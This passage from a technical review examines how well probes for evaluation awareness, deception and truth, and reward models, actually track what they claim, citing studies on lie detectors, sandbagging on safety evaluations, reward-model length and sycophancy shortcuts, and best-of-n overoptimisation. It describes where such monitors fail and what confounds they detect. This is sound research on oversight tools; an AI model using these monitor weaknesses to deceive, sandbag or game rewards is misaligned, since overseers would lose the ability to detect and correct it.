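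Noël's main experiment tests a common way of building these probes without benchmark questions. Researchers present the same tasks once as a test and once as real use, then take the difference between the average activations. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and combined them into 36 pairs. Across four models of different sizes, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models show more evaluation awareness, and this method could produce either result depending on the framings used.

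Some of the published scores are also close to what a meaningless probe would get. The usual score is the largest distance from an AUROC of 0.5, above or below, at any layer. Choosing the best of several dozen layers raises this score even when the probe's direction carries no information. Noël randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the test, and directions built this way reached 70 to 116% of the published scores for four models. Noël concludes only that this measure cannot show whether models represent being tested.

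The rivals may change as models grow. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to classify prompts as tests or real use and to explain their reasoning. Layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% of those given by models with around 12 billion. Most of the larger models' other reasons involved the prompt's purpose or a known benchmark they recalled. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. If the trend is real, though, dataset identity is especially hard to rule out as a rival in larger models, because they may recognise a question as coming from GSM8K without concluding that they are being tested.

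Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 matched pairs of short prompts, such as a prompt announcing a real user paired with one announcing an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probes separated prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK from real chatbot messages with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models tested. Only the training prompts were matched, and the two classes in the test come from different datasets.

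They then checked whether the probe's score on a MASK prompt predicted how strongly the model's output expressed awareness of being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it looks, because few outputs expressed any awareness. If a share p of outputs express awareness, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a rank correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)). That is 0.41 for the model that expressed awareness most often, in 6.1% of its outputs.

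Researchers can also match examples within a model's written reasoning. For some of the probes in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the positive examples are sentences in which a model first says that it may be in a test. The negative examples are sentences of similar length and format from reasoning that never mentions being in a test. This matching rules out layout as an explanation for what the probes detect, but they could still be detecting talk about tests, so they need testing on models that recognise a test without saying so.

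### A deception probe that transferred well

Several properties other than deception could plausibly explain a lie detector's success, and the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how far such a detector can transfer before anyone distinguishes between these explanations. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two alternative datasets. The first consists of the instructed pairs described earlier, in which only the instruction before a factual statement differs. The probe uses the activations for every token of the statement except the last five, so it must predict before the statement is complete. The second consists of short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

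The test data were much more realistic. They included the insider-trading scenario mentioned earlier and cases in which the model deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 across the test datasets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. This strong transfer rules out a detector that depends on the exact wording of the training instructions or on the subject of the training facts.

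Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nonetheless call the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". They acknowledge that the probe may partly detect text related to deception, since it gives much lower scores to ordinary chat. The 1% false positive rate may also understate how often the probe would flag honest responses that resemble deception, because chat about unrelated subjects contains few of them. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to judge from the transcripts whether the model had been deceptive, it performed about as well as the probe. The transcripts therefore contained enough evidence to identify most of the deception, so a probe could have scored well without detecting any hidden intention.

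### Falsehoods that deceive nobody

Gupta and colleagues tested how the probes treat honest responses that resemble deception. They rewrote the two training datasets so that the model said false or deceptive-sounding things without intending to mislead anyone. In one variant, the model completed factual statements sarcastically. In another, it played an actor rehearsing the part of a student with an excuse for late work, reciting the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The correct label for every response was "honest", so every response flagged as deceptive was a false positive.

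Both probes flagged 87 to 100% of the responses in four of the variants: sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, counterfactual statements, and recital. Both flagged fewer than 36% when the model spoke as a visiting alien, or when it paraphrased or translated someone else's deceptive line. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the statements, while the one trained on instructed pairs flagged 4%.

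These figures are hard to reconcile with a probe that responds selectively to an intention to deceive. They count less against the more modest claim that the probes detect known falsehoods, since sarcastic statements are known falsehoods. But the peasant results count against that claim too, at least for the probe trained on instructed pairs. That probe flagged almost none of the peasant's statements, even though they included claims the default assistant would deny, such as that the human eye can see evil spirits.

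The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the probes may have left many of the alien's statements unflagged because they were true. Translation and recital both use a deceptive line, but recital keeps the wording and has the model speak in character, while translation changes the language and casts the model as a professional translator. Either difference could explain why the probes flagged one and not the other.

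Gupta and colleagues report false positive rates but not AUROCs, so real deception might still score higher than sarcasm. They limit their conclusions to these two probes under these conditions. Within those limits, the results show that a threshold that works on ordinary chat would be useless where people ask for jokes, games and fiction.

### Separate probes for separate types of deception

One could respond that deception is too varied for one probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tests this idea on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, using the instructed-pair recipe and ten deception datasets. The general-purpose probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689, with individual results from 0.374 to 0.984. The paper then trains a separate probe on instruction pairs written for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies.

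The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, raised the mean by 0.032. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results, and the best of 16 probes tends to look good partly by luck. Two checks suggest luck isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the probe that was best on one half was also best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. On new synthetic data for each type, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, where random rankings would give about three, and it beat the general-purpose probe for 12.

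The study also compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. The researchers infer that the probes capture an intention to deceive and not the content of a statement. But a probe that detected the instructions would show the same pattern, because the same facts follow both instructions and so have little influence on what it learns. The synthetic test data don't separate the two explanations either, because their deceptive responses also come from prompts that ask for deception. These results therefore don't show that a probe matched to a known threat has learned the threat itself, though matching may well be good practice.

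In one of their examples, the general-purpose probe may be detecting another rival, disobedience. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving out or playing down information. Asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

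### Several rivals at once: true answers in the wrong mouth

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports conflict tests for this rival and several others. The researchers wrote prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a Victorian doctor who denies contagion and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. Three models each answered about 100 questions per persona, once as the default assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 answers in all. As discussed earlier, an answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the default assistant's belief.

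They first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every lie came with a persona prompt and every truthful answer with the assistant prompt, so a probe could have scored this well by detecting the prompt.

The next test put both answers under the same persona prompt, which removed the prompt as a cue. The conspiracy theorist said in one case that the government faked the Moon landing and in the other that the landing was real. This also reversed how two other rivals related to truth, because the truthful answer now disobeyed the prompt and was less likely for the model to say.

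Because this test changes several features together, a failure doesn't show which of them the probe relies on. The researchers therefore built a separate conflict set for each of three rivals:

- Likelihood: the model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points and in which it has mostly answered wrongly so far. By the final question, the false answer is more likely than the true one.
- Persona belief: the prompt says that a character called Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her.
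- Compliance: the prompt asks for a number in square brackets, and the model gives either the right number in round brackets or a wrong number in square ones.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama for five of the earlier probes and a new one the researchers designed. The first two rows are for the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| Training data | Answers under their own prompts | Both answers under the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
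|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

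The probe trained on instructed pairs fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when both answers shared the persona prompt, so much of its apparent success had come from differences between the prompts. The failures under that prompt cannot be explained only by the truthful answers having been pasted into a conversation where the model would not have produced them. When the researchers put both answers under the assistant prompt, the lies became the pasted text, but most of the earlier probes did better than under the persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe rose from 0.328 to 0.991. The probes' performance therefore also depends on whether the prompt favours the true answer or the false one.

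### What the compliance test does and doesn't explain

The researchers tested eight probes from previous work on Llama, one of them in two versions, and none convincingly passed the compliance test. Eight of the nine versions scored below chance, seven of them at 0.17 or less. The ninth scored 0.956, but it had ranked the persona answers mostly backwards under their own prompts (AUROC 0.196).

A score near zero shows that breaking the bracket rule affected these probes more than getting the sum wrong, but not that disobedience explains their failures elsewhere. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on compliance but 0.901 under the shared persona prompt, where the truthful answers were also the disobedient ones. The probe trained on simple facts shows a similar contrast. Ignoring a formatting rule and stepping out of character may be quite different features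 inside the model, even though both can fairly be called "non-compliance". Testing a rival may therefore require more than one conflict set, including at least one that resembles the setting where the detector will be used.

The result also depends on the model. On compliance, the same nine probes mostly scored below chance for Gemma 3 27B, but five of them scored above chance for Gemma 4 31B. Each probe must be retrained for each model, so a rival that dominates in one model may have little influence in another.

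### A probe trained on the conflicts

The researchers based the new probe's training data on their findings. Like the probe one row above it in the table, it is trained on true and false statements about cities and translations, in plain and negated form. They added questions about chemical symbols, each with an instruction that demands the wrong answer. For example, the instruction is to answer "No" whatever the question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive.

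In these forced-opposite examples, the false answer is always the obedient one, and it has over 99% of the two replies' combined probability. In the ordinary examples, the user asks for a fact, so the true statement is the obedient one. A probe that relied on obedience or likelihood would do badly on either the forced-opposite or the ordinary examples in the training data.

Intermediate versions of the probe show that most of the improvement on personas came from the choice of token, and most of the improvement on compliance from the forced-opposite questions. The original simple-fact probe read the last token of the statement and had an AUROC of 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Reading the end-of-reply token instead raised this to 0.898 with the same training statements. Putting the statements into a chat format made little difference. Adding forced-opposite questions then raised the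 AUROC to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000, even when the questions covered only cities and translations.

The perfect scores on the three conflict sets are not very strong evidence that the new probe tracks lying, because the researchers built the training data to break lying's links with compliance and likelihood, and the test sets break the same links. They say the probe's success there is not very surprising. The persona-belief score is a somewhat more independent result, since Nora does not appear in the training data, but that test is easy on Llama. Three earlier probes also scored 1.000 on it, and one of them scored only 0.325 when both answers shared a persona prompt.

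The score of 0.976 on the persona answers is better evidence, because nothing in the probe's training resembled a flat-earther's opinions. The probe had to transfer from statements about cities and chemical symbols to free-form answers on many subjects, with the prompt pushing in the wrong direction. On the two Gemma models it scored 0.900 and 0.988. It did worst on fictional worlds, with an AUROC of 0.693 for the British wizard on Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that a model's knowledge of such well-documented worlds may be entangled with its knowledge of the real world.

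The persona test does not rule out at least one rival, a detector of the assistant's ordinary voice, because the default assistant wrote all the truthful answers and the personas wrote all the false ones. Such a detector could use differences in style. For example, the assistant's answer about the Moon landing cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist's begins "It's obvious that". The new probe could not have learned these differences directly, since its training statements have no such contrast in style, but other probes might have. Adding true statements in the persona's voice and false ones in the assistant's would complete the set of combinations of truth and voice, just as Devbunova's two missing combinations did for format.

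### Passing every listed test and still failing

To use the "Did you lie?" probe, researchers ask the model after each answer whether it has just lied, then apply the probe to the activations at the model's yes or no. On Gemma 4, the probe separated the persona answers perfectly under their own prompts and scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. Judged by this list of rivals, it was as good as the new probe.

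When both answers shared the persona prompt, the detector's AUROC was 0.171. The persona's belief is the opposite of the assistant's on every question in this dataset, so the same scores would have an AUROC of 0.829 for detecting statements the persona believes to be false. But the persona-belief test had apparently ruled out the rival explanation that the detector tracks the persona's beliefs.

The researchers conclude that there are probably other rivals they have not identified. One candidate is that the model sometimes answers the follow-up question in character. A model playing a conspiracy theorist might well say that it had lied if its previous answer was that the Moon landing was real. The prompt about Nora mentions her belief without asking the model to argue for it, so the model may have answered that follow-up as the assistant. A new conflict set could test this by keeping the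 persona prompt for the answer, then telling the model to drop the role before asking whether it lied. If the probe's ranking then became correct, the problem would be that the model had been answering the follow-up in character, and a developer could fix it without retraining the probe.

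## Changing one attribute at a time: reward models

Reward models allow a more exact test than most conflict sets because a developer can rewrite an answer to change only one attribute and measure how much the score changes. This test is most needed for attributes that accompany human approval almost everywhere.

When people compare two answers, they often choose the longer one because it usually contains more information. Answers with headings and lists tend to be more careful, and confident answers tend to be better informed. Users are often right, so answers that agree with them often are too. Annotators who cannot check the facts may also judge answers directly by these signs. These patterns depend little on the prompt's topic, so a reward model that scored length, format, confidence or agreement would still match many human choices on new prompts.

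### Length in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the link with length in three collections of preference data.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 2% |
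| Stack | Votes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | Prompts designed to produce better and worse answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 27% |

The reward models were more accurate than the length rule, so they had learned something besides length. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce high-reward answers, then sorted the answers into 20-token length bands. On WebGPT, reward hardly rose within the bands. Nearly all the gain came from the answers getting longer, from an average of 100 tokens to 230.

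Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for being close to a target length. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56 to 64% of comparisons, while models trained on the real reward models won 58 to 63%. Other language models judged the comparisons and may be biased towards longer answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight ordinary answers won only 48 to 57% of the time, even though those answers were longer on two of the datasets. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for straying from the starting model pushed the length-trained models towards fuller descriptions.

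### What extreme distribution shifts missed

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, asked whether reward models learn to judge how well an answer follows instructions. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with its own training and test data. Some test sets were very different from the training data, while others contrasted instruction-following with another criterion the models were suspected of learning instead.

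A LLaMA-30B reward model trained to judge Python code chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time (an appendix gives 90%). This is weaker evidence of a general concept than it looks, because code-trained models were right only 59% of the time on questions that invite common misconceptions, and 42% of the time when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on data like the test data raised these figures to 94% and 95%, so the underlying model could make the distinction.

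One possible rival explanation, as with lie detectors, was that the reward models had learned to prefer likelier text. They chose the likelier answer in 70% of test cases and the correct answer in 66%. However, they did not choose the likelier answer much more often when doing so had worked better on their training data. Clymer and colleagues therefore doubt that the models had learned likelihood itself, and suggest they may favour features common in internet text.

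Results on a test for sycophancy (a preference for answers that pander to the user) depended on the reward model's training data. A model trained on pattern puzzles was right 94% of the time. One trained on general instructions was right about 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. We converted the 42% figure from the adjusted score that Clymer and colleagues report.

In one shift, the better answer was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test. The model kept using length even when 10% of its training examples contradicted the rule. For most shifts, 6 such examples out of 650 were enough to change the outcome completely.

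Newer benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 are harder, and reward models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard 7-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. It scored the preferred answer higher in 70.6% of new pairs from the same source but only 59.7% of pairs from four other collections. The best commercial reward models may do much better, but higher accuracy alone would not show which attributes they reward.

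### Measuring the effect of one attribute

To find out whether a reward model favours a confident tone, a developer might compare the average reward of confident and hedged answers in a dataset. The comparison misleads if the confident answers are also more accurate or better spelled. The quantity of interest is the change in reward when only the tone changes:

effect = average of [r(confident version) − r(hedged version)],

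where both versions answer the same prompt and are otherwise identical. This measures the rival's weight, which the earlier model of mixed detectors called β.

Researchers usually ask a language model to write the second version. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows that this introduces a new error, because the model also changes things it was told to leave alone. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos. The harmless rewrites of harmful requests described earlier may have the same problem.

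They solve this by rewriting every answer twice, first to the opposite tone and then back again, and comparing the two rewrites. The rewriter has corrected the typos in both. The following example uses an invented reward model that adds 0.3 for a confident tone, subtracts 1 for typos, and bases the rest of the score on the content.

| Answer | Original version | Reward for original | Reward after changing the tone | Reward after changing it back |
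|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hedged, with typos | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| B | Hedged, with typos | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| C | Confident, no typos | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| D | Confident, no typos | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Comparing the originals gives an effect of 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3, which combines the effects of tone, typos and content. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives differences of 1.3, 1.3, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.8. This removes the effect of content but still counts some of the benefit of corrected spelling as an effect of confidence. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect, 0.3, for every answer.

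Reber and colleagues tested the method where they could be fairly sure of the right result. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured how much the initial vowel affected a real reward model's scores, which should be hardly at all. One misspelled review had a reward of −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant raised the reward to −5.6, and rewriting it again to start with a vowel left it at −5.6. Over the whole dataset, the single rewrite made an initial vowel appear to lower the reward, and by more as the researchers added more typos. The double rewrite kept the estimated effect near zero.

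The side effects cancel if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward simply adds to the effects of everything else. Length may well break the first condition. A rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer and remove something to shorten it, and if it adds useful facts, the measured effect of length will include the effect of those facts. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute. They recommend reading samples of the rewrites, which is practical because rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

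For several leading reward models of the time, RATE gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the comparison of averages did. The RATE paper suggests that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a fair warning about the correlations in Singhal and colleagues' data, where longer answers may also have been better, but it doesn't explain their training results, in which optimising for reward made answers much longer. RATE also showed that a reward model designed to remove an earlier model's length bias had improved less than it first appeared, and may have started to penalise complex answers.

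### Repairing the training data

Two recent methods try to remove shortcuts during training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present Crome, which adds two kinds of example to the preference data. For the first kind, a language model lists attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality and relevance, and rewrites answers to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, the researchers pair two existing answers with an unrelated question, so that neither answers it, and label the pair a tie. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss on a tie is

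−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training therefore discourages the model from preferring, say, the longer of two irrelevant answers.

Crome raised the average accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter reward model of the standard type from 79.1% to 85.5% on the original RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant text. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly did better than the baselines on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, although it had not been trained on any of them.

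However, a reward model could satisfy the tie examples by ignoring length in irrelevant answers while still rewarding it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues tried a variant that covers this case. They rewrote the rejected answer to match the quality of the preferred one and labeled the two a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, and the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

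### Separating the representation

CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, changes the reward model's architecture. It splits the internal representation of an answer into two parts, which the researchers call causal and non-causal, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor is trained to predict human preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that predictor fail. A further term limits how much information the causal part can hold, and another ensures that the two parts together preserve the original representation.

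These terms do not identify which predictive features are causal. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the second predictor can use it, so training pushes length out of the non-causal part. Only the general limit on information discourages the model from encoding length in the causal part. The names of the parts are therefore not evidence of what they contain, and the case for CausalRM rests on its test results.

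In one test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. A rule that checked only for this phrase would be right in 80% of training pairs, counting ties as half. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered accuracy on new pairs from the same source by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. This is good evidence that CausalRM resists one planted shortcut. Yang and colleagues call it a test of sycophantic bias, but a fixed opening phrase has little to do with whether an answer agrees with the user's opinion.

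The length test for CausalRM is weaker. It groups correct maths solutions by length and compares the average reward in each group. CausalRM's averages barely varied, while the other reward models tended to score longer solutions lower. But longer solutions may belong to harder problems, so this is the kind of correlation RATE was designed to replace. The table shows how far the main experiments on the three methods cover the four attributes.

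| Attribute | RATE | Crome | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Changed by rewriting | Not isolated | Correlation only, in maths |
| Format and wording | Typos, as a side effect | Many meaning-preserving changes | One opening phrase |
| Confidence | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agreement with the user | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested directly |

### Choosing answers for high reward

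All these tests start from an attribute someone has thought of, but optimisation can expose others. The simplest form is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward model overvalues some rare kind of answer, best-of-n selection will pick one when n is large enough.

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answer to a maths question.

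| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and wrong | 50% | No | 0 |
| Clear and right | 49% | Yes | 2 |
| Very long and wrong | 1% | No | 3 |

On random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, this reward model scores the right one higher 98% of the time (0.50/0.51). It would get the same result on any new subject with the same mixture of answers. Best-of-n selection picks a right answer when the sample contains at least one right answer and no very long ones, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

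| n | Average reward of the chosen answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 49% |
| 4 | 1.91 | 90% |
| 16 | 2.15 | 85% |
| 64 | 2.47 | 53% |
| 256 | 2.92 | 8% |

The reward keeps rising, but accuracy peaks early and then collapses. Very long answers were too rare to affect the transfer test, but selection made them common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in real reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. It labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for the proxy's reward and tracked the gold reward.

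They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

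A gap between proxy and gold reward isn't enough to show that the proxy has a shortcut, because random noise can also produce one. If the proxy's score is the true value plus noise, selecting high scores favors answers whose noise happens to be positive. Gao and colleagues show that when the true value and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the true value still rises with the score, but more slowly. A fall in the true value is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut, though noise with a different distribution could also cause one. Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline to come from answers unlike the training data. They give the example of a proxy that learns to reward length from data where longer answers were always better, then keeps rewarding it beyond the point where it helps.

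The curves measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, which may itself depart from what people want. For example, if the gold model rewarded length, a proxy could learn that preference perfectly, and the gold curve would not show the problem.

### Later evidence from optimisation

For maths problems, the correct answers can replace a gold model. Yang and colleagues trained a language model against four reward models, including two earlier methods called GoalRM and InfoRM. The table gives averages over five maths datasets that were not used in training. The language model got 80.0% of the problems right before this training.

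| Reward model | Reward model's accuracy on pairs of solutions | Language model's accuracy after training against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

The first three reward models transferred almost equally well, with accuracies within a point of each other. But training against GoalRM raised the language model's accuracy by 8.5 points, while training against InfoRM reduced it by 30. As accuracy fell, the reward InfoRM predicted diverged sharply from the model's true performance, which suggests the model had learned to give answers that InfoRM scored too highly. These averages don't identify the shortcut, but a developer could look for it by reading wrong solutions with high rewards.

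Srivastava and colleagues had Crome and a standard reward model each pick the best of n answers, and had GPT-4 compare the picks. Crome's pick won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at n = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at n = 32. The lead grew because there were fewer ties. At every n, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, so the results show a steady advantage but do not show that the standard model deteriorates faster under heavier selection.

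Removing one known shortcut may not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and finds that quality rises and falls in a similar way. Correcting for length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward that selection could reach rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase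 it by only 40%. The same pattern held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

Their theoretical explanation is that a reward model cannot identify the best of a huge number of answers from a limited number of comparisons, however well it uses them. This explanation doesn't involve a shortcut, so we should expect true quality to plateau even when the reward model has the right concept. Developers should look instead for a decline in true quality, and for attributes that the highest-scoring answers share.

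### When people do prefer longer answers

Calling length a shortcut assumes that people don't want longer answers for their own sake. Singhal and colleagues concede that length may be a legitimate goal, because longer answers can be more informative. Their attempts to remove the reward model's preference for length had mixed results. When they balanced the training data so that preferred answers were no longer than rejected ones overall, the WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. But on Stack, a language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote much shorter answers than one trained the ordinary way, and the AI judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred the balanced model's answers only 44% of the time.

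Whether length counts as a rival depends on what the developer claims. If a developer claims that a reward model predicts annotators' choices, the annotators' preference for longer responses is part of the intended concept. But length is a rival if the developer claims that the model measures correctness, even if annotators strongly prefer longer responses.

Even the first claim requires the reward model to give length the same weight as people do, and a developer can check this by showing people the same rewritten pairs. Under the standard formula for preferences, the effect of 0.3 in the tone example implies that people will choose the confident version 57% of the time (σ(0.3) = 0.57). If they choose it only half the time, the reward model gives confidence too much weight. The check should include answers as extreme as those that optimisation produces, because people who prefer 200 words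 to 100 may not prefer 2,000 to 200. Gao and colleagues report that optimised models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

You can test whether a reward model favours agreement with the user by changing only the prompt and keeping the answer fixed. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the answer is "Sydney". In one version of the prompt the user says they think it is Sydney, and in the other they say they think it is Canberra. The answer is equally wrong in both, so if it gets a higher reward in the first version, the model is rewarding agreement with a mistake. A developer who claims that the model only predicts annotators' choices would still have to show that annotators favour the wrong answer by the same amount.

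## Reading failed and partial transfer: truth probes

Truth probes are classifiers that use a model's activations to score whether a statement is true. In some tests they have transferred almost perfectly, and in others they have almost always ranked false statements above true ones, sometimes within the same model. Such failures can reveal which feature a probe relies on, but they are easy to overinterpret.

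### How to read a transfer table

Researchers usually report transfer as a table of training sets against test sets. The AUROCs in this one are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on facts | Tested on negated facts | Tested on hard sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Negated facts | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Hard sums | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each row is one probe. The training and test data come from the same source on the diagonal, and every other cell is a transfer test. Some papers swap the rows and columns, so the layout is worth checking first.

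The most useful comparison for a transfer score is the diagonal score in the same column, which shows roughly how well a linear probe can do on that test set when it is trained on the same kind of data. The facts probe scores only 0.54 on hard sums, but a probe trained on hard sums does little better, so there was little for a linear probe to find. On negated facts, the facts probe scores 0.05, while a probe trained on negated facts scores 0.99.

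A score of 0.05 carries as much ranking information as one of 0.95, so the probe must be detecting something closely related to truth, but with the direction reversed on this data. However, knowing when to reverse the probe's outputs requires labelled examples from the new source, and a monitor deployed without them will flag true statements and pass false ones. A score near 0.5 can mean that the probe detects nothing relevant, or that it ranks half the cases correctly and the other half backwards.

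Papers often summarise such a table with two averages, one for the diagonal and one for the other cells. *TriLens* (2026) presents a detector for false answers that, across four datasets, averages 0.907 on the diagonal and 0.848 elsewhere. A classifier that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023 averages 0.778 and 0.678 on the same datasets. An average of 0.678 could come from twelve similar scores, or from eleven scores of 0.73 and one of 0.10. The lowest score therefore matters too, and for the *TriLens* detector it is above 0.79.

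Very high and very low scores should both be compared with the scores of random directions. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained a probe on cases where a text contradicts what a model learned in training, then tested it on a related failure. Yen altered a year in a biography and had the model split the text into separate claims, and the model sometimes restored the original year it had learned in training. One test set had 108 claims with the original year and 62 with the altered one. With samples of that size, the AUROC of an uninformative score should fall between about 0.41 and 0.59 by chance. But 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91 at the last layer, presumably because the two groups of claims differ in so many ways that almost any direction picks up some difference.

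The trained probe scored 0.18 at one layer, which is within the range of random directions, so the apparent inversion could be chance. Its best score on this test set, 0.98, beat random directions after correction for the number of layers, but not when Yen drew the directions to match how the claims' activations vary.

### The problem of "not"

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on a model's activations for true and false statements about several subjects, and it could also classify statements about a subject not used in training. Burns and colleagues found a way to look for truth without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction in the activations separates true from false statements, and does so on new topics and sentence structures as well.

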